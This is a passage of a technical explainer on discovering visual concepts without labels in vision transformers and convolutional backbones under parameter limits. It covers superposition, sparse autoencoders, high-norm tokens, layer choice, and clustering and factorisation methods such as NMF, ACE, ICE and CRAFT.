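# Finding visual concepts in vision transformers without labels when parameters are limited

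## Visual concepts, backbones and parameter budgets

Concept discovery is the search for patterns that people can recognise, such as an eye, a wheel or a striped texture, in the numbers that an image model computes internally. It is part of interpretability research, which studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. Training adjusts millions of weights until a network does its task well, but it doesn't name the patterns the network learns to represent. Researchers therefore have to infer from the model's internal numbers whether, for example, it identifies buses by their wheels or by the road beneath them.

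Finding visual concepts without labels means that nobody has marked in advance which images, or parts of images, show a given concept, such as a wheel. The image model itself may still have been trained on labelled images.

The backbone is the trained image model under study. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, and allows for concepts that people have no words for. Work on images usually needs a narrower definition, in which a concept is a pattern in activations that people can recognise from the images or regions that express it. This definition excludes patterns that a backbone may rely on but that nobody would recognise.

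### One image through three kinds of backbone

A vision transformer (ViT) with patches of 16 × 16 pixels divides a 224 × 224 colour photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a patch token. In the small model, ViT-S, this vector has 384 numbers. DINOv3, a family of backbones that Meta released in 2025, adds a class token, which summarises the whole image, and four register tokens, which give the network working space not tied to any part of the image. This makes 201 tokens in total, according to a DINOv3 model card on Hugging Face, so ViT-S represents the photograph as a table of 201 rows and 384 columns.

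The table then passes through a series of identical blocks, 12 of them in ViT-S. Each block first applies attention, which moves information between tokens. From every token it computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In this way the token for a dog's ear can pick up information from the patch that shows the snout. A small two-layer network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it. Leaving out a normalising step, with *h* as the table of tokens:

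*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)  
*h*(next) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every block only adds to it, so the table keeps the same shape throughout, and every layer has one vector for each of the same 196 squares. But by the later layers, attention has mixed in information from other squares, so the vector at the ear describes more than the 256 pixels in its own square.

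A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. It has no tokens and, in its classic form, no attention. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly each neighbourhood matches that filter. An activation is the list of all channel values at one grid position. The four stages of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, produce grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 positions, while the activations lengthen from 256 to 2,048 numbers. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, shrinks its grid in the same way.

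Swin is a transformer built on such a shrinking grid, and is the usual example of a hierarchical network. It starts from patches of 4 × 4 pixels and restricts attention to windows of 7 × 7 tokens. Alternate blocks shift the windows so that information crosses their borders. Between stages, Swin merges each group of four neighbouring tokens into one, which lowers the resolution, whereas a plain ViT keeps it fixed. ResNet and ConvNeXt are also hierarchical in this sense, but they don't use attention.

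| Backbone | Activations after the first block or stage | Activations after the last |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (plain transformer) | 14 × 14 positions, 384 numbers each | 14 × 14 positions, 384 numbers each |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 56 × 56 positions, 256 numbers each | 7 × 7 positions, 2,048 numbers each |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 56 × 56 positions, 96 numbers each | 7 × 7 positions, 768 numbers each |
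| Swin-T (hierarchical transformer) | 56 × 56 positions, 96 numbers each | 7 × 7 positions, 768 numbers each |

These shapes make architectures harder to compare. A ViT's last layer produces 196 vectors per photograph, while the last layers of the other three produce 49. A concept that fills one small region may therefore have several vectors to itself in a ViT but share one with its surroundings in the others. Vector length also varies. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) lists last-layer lengths from 384 for DINOv3's ViT-S to 4,096 for DINOv3's largest transformer, with ResNet-50 at 2,048 and DINOv3's ConvNeXt models between 768 and 1,536.

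### Why a single neuron makes a poor concept

The obvious way to look for concepts is to take one neuron, meaning a single coordinate of the activation vector, and see what the images that activate it most have in common. This sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, that clearly detect curves. But the method often fails because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes one such neuron, first reported in 2017, that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Barez and colleagues' definition of polysemantic also requires that changing the neuron's value affect behaviour connected with each of the concepts.

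In a plain ViT, nothing favours one set of axes in the residual stream over another. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could multiply every vector in a transformer's residual stream by an invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that read from the stream, and get a network that behaves identically with entirely different coordinates. Convolutional networks, however, apply a nonlinear function to each channel separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with channels. Reading concepts from single neurons is therefore a more reasonable first attempt on ResNet-50 than on the patch tokens of a ViT.

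The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features overlapping directions. ("Feature" is the usual word for a property that a network represents, whether or not people recognise it.) *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the example of three features in two dimensions. These can be drawn as three arrows of length one from the centre of a graph whose horizontal and vertical axes are the two neurons. "Eye" points straight up, "wheel" down to the right and "stripes" down to the left, with 120 degrees between each pair. The vertical neuron is strongly positive for an eye and weakly negative for a wheel or stripes, and the horizontal neuron is positive for a wheel, negative for stripes and zero for an eye, so each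 neuron responds to more than one feature.

Each feature can still be measured by projecting the activation onto its arrow and setting negative results to zero. If only an eye is present, with strength 1, the projections onto the eye, wheel and stripes arrows are 1, −½ and −½, so setting the negatives to zero gives exactly the right answer. If an eye and a wheel are present at equal strength, each is measured at half its true strength, and stripes are correctly measured at zero. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, as it is for an empty patch, so no method of reading the activation can distinguish the two cases.

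Superposition thus helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of representing two features in one dimension when each is present independently with probability *p*. Storing only one feature and always guessing that the other is absent gives an expected squared error of *p*. Pointing the features in opposite directions, and reading positive values as the first and negative values as the second, fails only when both are present, for a total expected error of 2*p*². The errors are 0.01 and 0.0002 respectively at *p* = 0.01, but they are equal at *p* = ½.

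Small networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear how far this carried over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still classed superposition as a hypothesis.

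Neurons can be polysemantic even when there is room for every feature, so finding polysemantic neurons does not settle the question. Shi and colleagues show how rotation can produce them. They take two features at right angles, each on its own neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed by theory and experiment that random starting weights can assign two features to one neuron, and that training then strengthens the overlap. As in the birthday problem, such collisions are likely even when neurons far outnumber features. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, about eight pairs of features will start out best matched to the same neuron. The effect should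 be weaker where features often occur together, because sharing a neuron then causes errors that training can correct.

All these accounts are reasons to look for directions in the whole activation space, as dictionary methods do. These methods rebuild activations from a dictionary, which is a set of vectors called atoms, and each atom is a candidate concept. If features are merely rotated, a dictionary needs no more atoms than the activation has dimensions, but under superposition it needs more, perhaps many more. Both explanations assume that a concept is a single direction, but Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some quantities vary along curves and some concepts span several dimensions.

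### Discovering a concept and testing for one

Much of the older work on concepts requires a researcher to name the concept first. To train a linear probe for "eye", for example, the researcher gathers one layer's activations for patches with and without eyes and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's accuracy on new examples measures how easily the concept can be read from that layer. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, also start with a linear classifier, trained to separate activations for examples of the concept from those for other images. The method takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's direction and measures how much the model's score for a class, such as "zebra", changes as an activation moves along it.

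Both methods are supervised, so they can test only for concepts chosen in advance. For example, a probe trained to detect eyes will not discover wheels. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the backbone uses it. After a failure, the information may still be present in a form the probe cannot read. In the example with two features in one dimension, the best linear reader leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however sparse the features become, while a nonlinear reader approaches perfect recovery as the features become sparser.

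Unsupervised discovery finds candidate directions from activations alone and names them afterwards. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with confirmation, which starts from a named concept. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv3 patch tokens. This small network learns to rebuild each activation from a few of its 16,384 directions, called atoms. They then checked the atoms against the object labels in ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes.

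Such work usually still uses labels somewhere. In that experiment, Beattie and colleagues learned the atoms without labels, but they fitted many dictionaries and chose which one to report by its score on ADE20K's labelled training images. A user with no labels would have to choose by some other criterion and might choose a worse dictionary. The experiment also measures rediscovery of things people had already named, as a scored test must, and Beattie and colleagues leave the discovery of unknown phenomena to future work.

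### Two parameter budgets

A parameter budget is a limit on the number of learned weights. Concept discovery has two, one for the backbone and one for the dictionary.

The three DINOv3 transformers that matter most under a tight budget are ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, with about 22, 86 and 303 million weights. Published counts differ slightly. *DINOv3* (2025) gives 21, 86 and 300 million, while *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) gives 22, 86 and 307 million. Nearly all the weights are in the transformer blocks, so the totals can be estimated from the number and size of the blocks. If *d* is the activation length, attention needs four *d* × *d* matrices and an MLP that widens the vector fourfold needs the equivalent of eight more, so each block has 12*d*² weights. *Growing to See* (2026) lists ViT-L with 24 blocks and a *d* of 1,024, which gives 24 × 12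 × 1,024², or about 302 million weights.

The dictionary's weights depend on its width, the number of atoms. A standard sparse autoencoder stores one vector per atom for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation, or about 2*nd* weights for *n* atoms. Dividing the width by *d* gives the expansion factor, 16 for the dictionary that Beattie and colleagues fitted to ViT-L. Moving to a smaller backbone, one can keep either the width or the expansion factor, and the bills are quite different:

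| Backbone | Activation length | Backbone weights | Dictionary weights at 16,384 atoms | Dictionary weights at expansion factor 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 384 | 22 million | 12.6 million | 4.7 million (6,144 atoms) |
| ViT-B | 768 | 86 million | 25.2 million | 18.9 million (12,288 atoms) |
| ViT-L | 1,024 | 303 million | 33.6 million | 33.6 million (16,384 atoms) |

A dictionary of fixed width increases the parameter count of ViT-L by about a ninth and that of ViT-S by more than half. Even so, choosing ViT-S over ViT-L cuts the combined total from about 337 million parameters to about 35 million.

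The limiting budget depends on who is doing the work. *DINOv3* presents ViT-S as a model for laptops and other constrained devices, and its ConvNeXt models, with 29 to 198 million weights, for hardware better suited to convolutions. A phone or camera must have room for the backbone, but it needs room for the dictionary only if the device itself reports concepts. An engineer who inspects the model beforehand can keep the dictionary on a server. A small laboratory can download a trained backbone, but must then run it over many images and train the dictionary itself. Beattie and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries on 100 million patches. At two bytes per number, storing the activations for that many patches takes about 205 gigabytes with ViT-L and 77 with ViT-S.

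Weight counts are also a poor guide to computing time. *DINOv3* estimates that the smallest ConvNeXt needs 5 billion operations to process a 256×256-pixel image and a slightly enlarged ViT-S needs 16 billion, although each has 29 million weights.

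## Collecting activations: layers, tokens and image regions

Every method for finding concepts starts from a table of activations. To build one, a researcher runs a set of images through the frozen backbone and saves the vectors for chosen tokens at a chosen layer, one per row. The later steps use only this table, so they cannot find a concept that isn't encoded in those tokens at that layer.

The images need no labels. Many studies use ImageNet-1k, which has more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ignore the classes. Saving every token is rarely necessary, because many patches in a photograph have similar content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) sampled four random patch tokens per ImageNet photograph from CLIP, a family of backbones trained to match photographs with their captions. That gives about five million rows, whereas keeping every patch token from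 a ViT with 14-pixel patches would give more than 300 million.

### What the grid can resolve

A square image *Y* pixels wide, cut into patches *P* pixels wide, gives (*Y*/*P*)² positions. An image 224 pixels wide gives 196 patch tokens with 16-pixel patches and 256 with 14-pixel patches. By their last stage, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and Swin have reduced resolution by a factor of 32, so the same image gives 49 positions, each corresponding to a cell 32 pixels wide.

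| Cell width | Grid | Positions | Pixels per cell | Object width that guarantees one full cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 16 × 16 | 256 | 196 | 27 pixels |
| 16 pixels | 14 × 14 | 196 | 256 | 31 pixels |
| 32 pixels | 7 × 7 | 49 | 1,024 | 63 pixels |

The last column gives the width a square object needs to fill at least one cell wherever it falls. In the worst case, the object starts one pixel past a cell border, so it needs *P* − 1 pixels to reach the next border and *P* more to fill a cell, or 2*P* − 1 in all. An eye 40 pixels across always fills at least one cell in either ViT, but may fill none in the last stage of a hierarchical network. That network can still detect the eye, because each activation also draws on pixels outside its cell, but every vector that describes the eye may also describe some of the face.

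Alignment with the patch grid can matter even for patterns smaller than a patch. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, found an atom in the earliest layer of a ViT that responds to L-shaped corners when they fall within a patch, but not when they are split across patches.

Enlarging the image gives a finer grid with almost no extra weights. One CLIP backbone takes 336-pixel images with 14-pixel patches, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. This takes more computing time than 224-pixel images, because there are 2.25 times as many patch tokens and attention makes about five times as many comparisons.

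### Patch tokens, class tokens, pooled vectors and crops

Patch tokens are the natural choice for concepts with a location, such as an eye or a wheel, because each token corresponds to one square of the image. But each image has many of them, and in later layers they also contain information about other parts of the image.

The class token gives one row per image. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, used only class tokens, so 100,000 training images gave them 100,000 rows instead of 19.6 million. They say they did this for clarity, because information about the whole image can leak into patch tokens and make them hard to interpret as local. The drawback is that a class token represents the main subject better than other objects. In a 2025 experiment they cite, which used images with several objects, the class token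 identified the main object well, but patch tokens on the other objects identified those objects better than the class token did.

Class and patch tokens can go in one table, but combining them is awkward. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that some dimensions are used by only one type of token, and that the two types share fewer dimensions in deeper layers. In a ViT with 196 patches, only one row in 197 would also be a class token, so a small dictionary could represent class tokens badly with little effect on its average error.

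Pooling usually means averaging all the patch tokens of an image. Backbones without a class token, such as Swin, classify images from this average. The average is compact, but a concept found in only one of 196 patches contributes just 1/196 of it. Concepts can also cancel out. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, if one patch shows an eye, another a wheel and a third stripes, their average activation is zero. Decomposing each patch first and then averaging the codes gives one third for each concept. Pooling after decomposition is therefore safer where storage allows.

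Another option is to cut out a region, enlarge it and run it through the backbone alone. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, a 64-pixel square normally covers the area of 16 patches. Enlarged to 224 pixels, it fills all 196. Its activations also can't contain information from the rest of the photograph, so they are easier to attribute to the region. But each region needs its own run, and the backbone may process a blurred, isolated wheel differently from a wheel on a bus. If the region comes from a segmentation that follows an object's outline, the researcher must also fill the space around it, for example with plain grey, and the backbone may respond to the fill. Running the whole photograph once and averaging the patch tokens inside the region takes less computation. This keeps the surrounding context, which still influences the activations.

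### High-norm tokens and registers

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues reported that large ViTs turn about 2 per cent of patch tokens, mostly in plain background, into vectors with an unusually large norm, or length. These tokens hold little detail about their own patches but much information about the whole image, so the backbone seems to use them as working space. The researchers proposed adding register tokens to prevent this.

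High-norm tokens cause two problems for concept discovery. First, an atom that is active on a patch of empty sky may reflect a dog elsewhere in the photograph, which makes the map of where a concept occurs misleading. Second, most methods minimise squared error, so a token with ten times the norm of the others contributes a hundred times as much to the loss for the same relative error. Scaling every vector to the same length fixes only the second problem.

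Ro and colleagues showed that high-norm tokens are only loosely related to image content. They cropped each photograph twice, shifting the second crop by one patch across and one down, so that most patches appeared in both crops with identical pixels. They then measured how far the last layer's attention moved between the crops. In CLIP's ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, attention to high-norm tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths, compared with 2.5 for attention to other tokens. In ViT-L with 14-pixel patches, the figures were 4.4 and 1.3.

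Ro and colleagues applied the same test to the atoms of sparse autoencoders and separated stable atoms, whose activity stayed in place, from movable atoms, whose activity moved. The movable atoms responded mainly to high-norm tokens and made up 29 per cent of the ViT-B dictionary and 15 per cent of the ViT-L one. Removing their contribution from ViT-B's patch tokens barely changed a simple segmentation model's score on ADE20K, from 25.9 to 26.0 out of 100, while removing the stable atoms' contribution cut it to 11.7. This suggests that dropping high-norm tokens should lose little information about local concepts and leave more of a small dictionary for other features. The evidence is indirect because the study removed atoms rather than tokens, and because the stable atoms in the 336-pixel model were also strongly active on high-norm tokens.

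Small backbones can also have high-norm tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports them in the small version of DeiT3 and the base version of OpenCLIP, but not in the base version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. It also reports tokens that attract unusual amounts of attention without having a high norm. It is best to plot the norms at the chosen layer before setting a cutoff, because a rule that drops the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest norms will discard ordinary patches if the backbone has no outliers. For backbones released without registers, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix that edits the activations of the neurons that create high-norm tokens and needs no retraining.

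Register tokens may be worth keeping in the table, though they are easy to leave out because they have their own rows. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens at layer 8 of DINOv2's small model, then had a vision-language model describe the images that activated each atom. Register atoms tended towards high-level concepts, and high-norm atoms towards background and texture. But high-norm tokens sit mostly in plain background, so descriptions of their patches would mention background whatever the tokens contained. A check with CLIP agreed with the descriptions, but it was also qualitative.

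Varma and colleagues found that switching off the five most active register atoms reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for high-norm atoms. Switching off the five least active register atoms reduced it by 47 per cent, so they concluded that the damage came from disrupting the registers in general and not from losing particular concepts. Replacing one of the four registers with its average value had almost no effect, while replacing two reduced the similarity to about one half. Registers should therefore stay in the backbone while it runs, even if their rows are left out of the activation table.

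### What appears at which depth

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) compared four ViTs, each with 12 blocks and 768 neurons per block at the point they measured. One was trained on class labels. The others were DINOv2, CLIP and MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images. An automatic method chose the best-fitting label for each neuron from 20,000 common English words. They kept the labels with above-average scores in each layer, which left about 310 to 330 neurons.

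Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, about half as many as late layers, because early neurons often duplicated one another. For example, 19 neurons in the first layer of the label-trained model had the label "green". Colours were the largest category in the earliest layers, textures and materials were prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the later layers. ResNet-50 followed much the same order, with more textures in the middle layers. Further training on bird species or blood cells reduced the number of different concepts in late layers, so activations should come from the version of the backbone that will be used.

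This experiment relied on single neurons and cannot show which layers are easiest to interpret, because the scoring rule kept a similar number of neurons at every depth. Kim and colleagues avoided both limits by training sparse autoencoders throughout three ViT-B backbones (a model trained with labels, CLIP, and DINOv2 with registers). They annotated 200 atoms per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, and found a similar progression from colours and lines to object parts and objects. By layer 5 of the label-trained model, one atom responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

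In a separate blind test, the researchers and 16 non-specialists rated a mixture of atoms and neurons, 640 per layer. Both groups found the atoms easier to interpret than the neurons at every depth. Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers, where some atoms represented things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. Raters could interpret early atoms only when they saw the patches that activated them, because many respond to a single patch and the pattern isn't apparent from the whole photograph. Other early atoms respond to a particular row or column whatever the image shows. Averaging each atom's activity by position identifies these so they can be set aside.

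Kim and colleagues found that deeper layers generally needed more dictionary atoms, or more active atoms per token, to reach the same reconstruction quality, although the last two layers needed fewer. The DINOv3 experiments in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* varied both layer and backbone size, so they are relevant to choosing a small backbone.

A concept's best layer can change while the backbone trains. Järve and colleagues trained a ViT-Tiny, with 12 blocks and 192-dimensional activations, on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs. They fitted 960-atom dictionaries to its class tokens at many points in training. To trace an atom, they ranked the test images by how strongly each one activated it, and looked for a similar ranking at other layers and epochs. They compared this ranking with those produced by applying the same atom to the other activations and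 by the closest match among the atoms learned there, and kept the higher correlation. An atom counted as migrating if its centre moved by more than one layer.

Atoms moved mostly towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. The shift averaged about 2.5 layers where it was strongest, and no more than about 4 per cent of atoms moved deeper at any point. Deep layers also settled sooner than shallow ones. For a small backbone trained from scratch, it is therefore better to choose the layer after training has finished, because a layer that suits a half-trained model may not be the best one at the end. These results come from single training runs of models trained with labels and cover only class tokens, so patch tokens may behave differently.

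### Combining depths with NAVE

A researcher need not settle on one layer. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, introduced NAVE (Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations), which can group image positions by their activations at several depths together. It works as follows:

1. Take the activation grid from each chosen layer and enlarge it to a common resolution by interpolation.
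2. Scale every vector to length one, then divide it by one plus the number of channels in its layer.
3. Join the vectors from the different layers at each position into one long vector.
4. Cluster the positions, by default with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

The result is a map of regions that the backbone processes similarly. The division in the second step gives narrower layers more influence. If a 1,024-channel layer is joined to a 2,048-channel layer, equal differences in direction count about four times as much in the narrower one, because k-means uses squared distances. In a ResNet, the narrower layer is the earlier one and has the finer grid.

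Combining layers makes most sense in hierarchical networks, where an earlier stage can supply sharper outlines and the last stage more information about objects. Boubekki and colleagues used the last three blocks of a ResNet-18 and the last two of a ResNet-50, but only the last block of a ViT. A plain ViT has less to gain from combining layers because it has the same grid at every depth and its residual stream carries earlier information forward. Boubekki and colleagues illustrate the effect of layer choice with example images but report no scores for it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

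NAVE's regions reflect what the backbone has learned. On VOC07, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around objects, the best-matching of five clusters located an object in 68.7 per cent of images for a ViT-S trained on ImageNet-1k and 45.2 per cent for an untrained one. Choosing the best match requires the annotations, so these figures overstate what a user without labels would achieve. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the result slightly, from 66.0 to 66.5 per cent for ViT-S and from 63.8 to 65.7 per cent for ViT-B.

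Clustering many images together gives regions that can be compared between photographs. Boubekki and colleagues did this for all the training images of birds in a small dataset, and one cluster contained heads, tails, eyes and long feathers. It also contained a watermark from one photograph, which suggests that the network processed the watermark much like part of a bird.

NAVE uses only a handful of clusters, so longer vectors add little to what it must store, but they make a sparse autoencoder much larger. Joining all 12 layers of ViT-S would give vectors of 4,608 numbers. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms would then need about 151 million weights, nearly seven times as many as the backbone, compared with 12.6 million for a single layer.

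## Finding concepts by clustering and matrix factorisation

The simplest unsupervised methods look for a short list of vectors that can rebuild the whole activation table. Call the table *A*, with one row per activation and *d* columns. The dictionary *V* has *k* rows, one per atom, and the code matrix *U* holds the weight of each atom in each activation. The task is to choose *U* and *V* so that

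*A* ≈ *UV*

with the smallest total squared error, ‖*A* − *UV*‖². Researchers developed several ways of doing this separately. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they all solve this one problem and differ only in the constraints they put on *U* and *V*.

The constraints matter because a low reconstruction error doesn't determine the atoms. For any invertible matrix *R*, (*UR*)(*R*⁻¹*V*) equals *UV*, so blending the atoms and adjusting the codes to match gives exactly the same reconstruction. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, stress that this problem also affects newer methods such as sparse autoencoders.

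### Four sets of constraints

K-means represents each activation by one atom with a weight of 1. The error for an activation is its squared distance from that atom, so the algorithm assigns each activation to the nearest atom. It then moves each atom to the average of its assigned activations, which minimises the error for those assignments. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

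Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be orthogonal and to have length one. The best weight for an atom is then the activation's projection onto it, and the error is the activation's squared length minus the sum of its squared projections. PCA therefore picks the directions with the largest squared projections. If one first subtracts the average activation from every row, as is usual, these are the directions of greatest variance. No method with the same number of atoms can have a lower error, because *k* orthogonal atoms can span the same space as any other *k* atoms. But weights can be negative, and nearly every atom has a nonzero weight for every activation. Fel, Boutin and colleagues also point out that when all the images come from one class, PCA may miss features the images share. For example, if every photograph of a dog shows its head, the head adds little variance,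 so PCA may not find it.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in *U* or *V*. Atoms can then only add and never cancel, which favours atoms that represent parts. Finding the best *U* and *V* together is hard, but finding one while the other stays fixed is a standard problem in which every local minimum is also a global one. NMF programs update *U* and *V* in turn, and the solution they reach may depend on the starting values.

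Semi-NMF keeps the ban on negative weights but lets atoms contain any numbers.

| Method | Weights in the codes | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | one weight of 1, the rest 0 | any |
| PCA | any | orthogonal, length one |
| NMF | zero or positive | zero or positive numbers only |
| Semi-NMF | zero or positive | any |

### Four patches and two atoms

Suppose activations have three numbers, an eye produces (2, 0, 1) and a wheel produces (0, 3, 1). Four patches have the activations (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1), (2, 3, 2) and (4, 0, 2). With two atoms, NMF can rebuild all of them exactly:

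| Activation | Eye weight | Wheel weight | k-means cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | first |
| (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 | second |
| (2, 3, 2) | 1 | 1 | second |
| (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | first |

The third patch contains both concepts, but k-means must put it in one cluster. The best two clusters group it with the wheel and have centres at (3, 0, 1.5) and (1, 3, 1.5). The codes therefore omit the eye in the third patch, and the "wheel" atom is a wheel plus half an eye. A third cluster helps only partly. Giving the mixed patch its own cluster reduces the error exactly as much as separating the weak eye from the strong one, so k-means does not favour the more useful split. Scaling all activations to the same length first would remove differences in strength, but mixtures would still be a problem.

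PCA, applied here without subtracting the average, also rebuilds the patches exactly. Its atoms are roughly (0.73, 0.46, 0.51), a blend of eye and wheel, and (0.54, −0.84, −0.01), which is positive for an eye and negative for a wheel. Neither atom is a concept by itself. The eye patch has weights of 1.97 and 1.06, and the wheel patch has weights of 1.88 and −2.54.

Limiting each activation to one atom also worsens the reconstruction of real patch tokens. When Beattie and colleagues fitted these methods to DINOv3's ViT-L, k-means with 16,384 clusters left 51 per cent of the variance unexplained, while PCA with 256 atoms left 29 per cent. Semi-NMF left 30 per cent, but used an average of 256 atoms per patch, so forbidding negative weights doesn't by itself make codes sparse.

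### Negative numbers in transformer tokens

ResNet-50 ends each block with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its activations suit NMF. The residual stream of a ViT has no such step, and each block can add negative values to it. The residual streams of ConvNeXt and Swin can also contain negative values.

Plain NMF cannot represent negative values, because *U* and *V* contain no negative numbers and so neither does *UV*. The closest it can get to an entry of −3 is 0, a squared error of 9, however many atoms it uses. Replacing negative entries with zero beforehand discards the same information but leaves it out of the measured error. Adding a constant to every entry makes the table non-negative, but the atoms must then represent the constant as well as the concepts. A third option is to store positive and negative parts in separate columns, which doubles the length of each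 atom, from 384 to 768 numbers for ViT-S.

Semi-NMF avoids these workarounds, but its solutions are less constrained. In the example, NMF has only one exact solution with two atoms, apart from their order and scale, because subtracting any amount of one atom from the other would produce a negative number. Semi-NMF could replace the eye atom with (2, −1.5, 0.5), which is an eye minus half a wheel. The reconstruction would still be perfect, with every weight zero or positive, but a patch showing only an eye would appear to contain half a wheel. Archetypal analysis, which Rocchi and colleagues include in their framework, guards against this by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. None of the four patches has a negative second number, so no weighted average of them can have one.

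### ACE, ICE and CRAFT

Three methods introduced clustering and factorisation to research on visual concepts. Each was designed to explain how a classifier recognises a single class.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which uses k-means:

1. Take 50 images of one class and divide each into 15, then 50, then 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. This gives 7,250 segments.
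2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, with grey filling any space around it, and record its activation at one layer.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters. Keep the 40 segments nearest each centre and discard clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
4. Rank the remaining clusters by their TCAV score, which comes from the supervised work on concept activation vectors. This is the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the concept's direction.

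ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball" when applied to Inception-V3, a convolutional network. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. The method can also return near-duplicate concepts, such as calm, wavy and shiny sea. Discarding clusters that come from only a few images makes the results tidier, but it could hide a rare cue that the network relies on, such as a watermark.

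*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, which uses positions in the network's own activation grid instead of segments. ICE runs whole images of one class through a convolutional network, stacks the activations from every position of the last grid into one table and factorises it, preferably with NMF. An atom's weights across the grid form a map of where the concept occurs, and their average is the concept's score for the image. The method is called "invertible" because one can put *UV* back into the network in place of *A* and measure how much the predictions change. This is difficult with ACE because it discards segments.

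ICE's ranking is exact when only averaging and a linear layer follow the chosen grid. If **w** is the vector of class weights, *b* a constant, **v**ⱼ an atom and *ū*ⱼ its average weight over the image, then

class score = Σⱼ *ū*ⱼ(**v**ⱼ · **w**) + (average reconstruction error · **w**) + *b*

The importance of atom *j* is **v**ⱼ · **w**, which is the same for every image. For earlier layers, ICE takes the slope of the class score in the atom's direction and averages it over many activations.

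Zhang and colleagues compared the atoms that different constraints produce by asking 157 people to match a highlighted image region to the right concept. People did significantly better with NMF than with PCA on all three combinations of network and dataset, but better than with k-means on only one. NMF's advantage over k-means is therefore clearer in how accurately it reconstructs activations than in how easily people recognise its concepts.

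CRAFT, short for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization, adds a way to split unclear concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, describe these steps:

1. Select the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut rectangular crops from them and enlarge each to the input size. This needs no grey filling, and modern networks often see such crops in training.
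3. Record one activation per crop, averaging over the grid in a convolutional network, and factorise the table with NMF.
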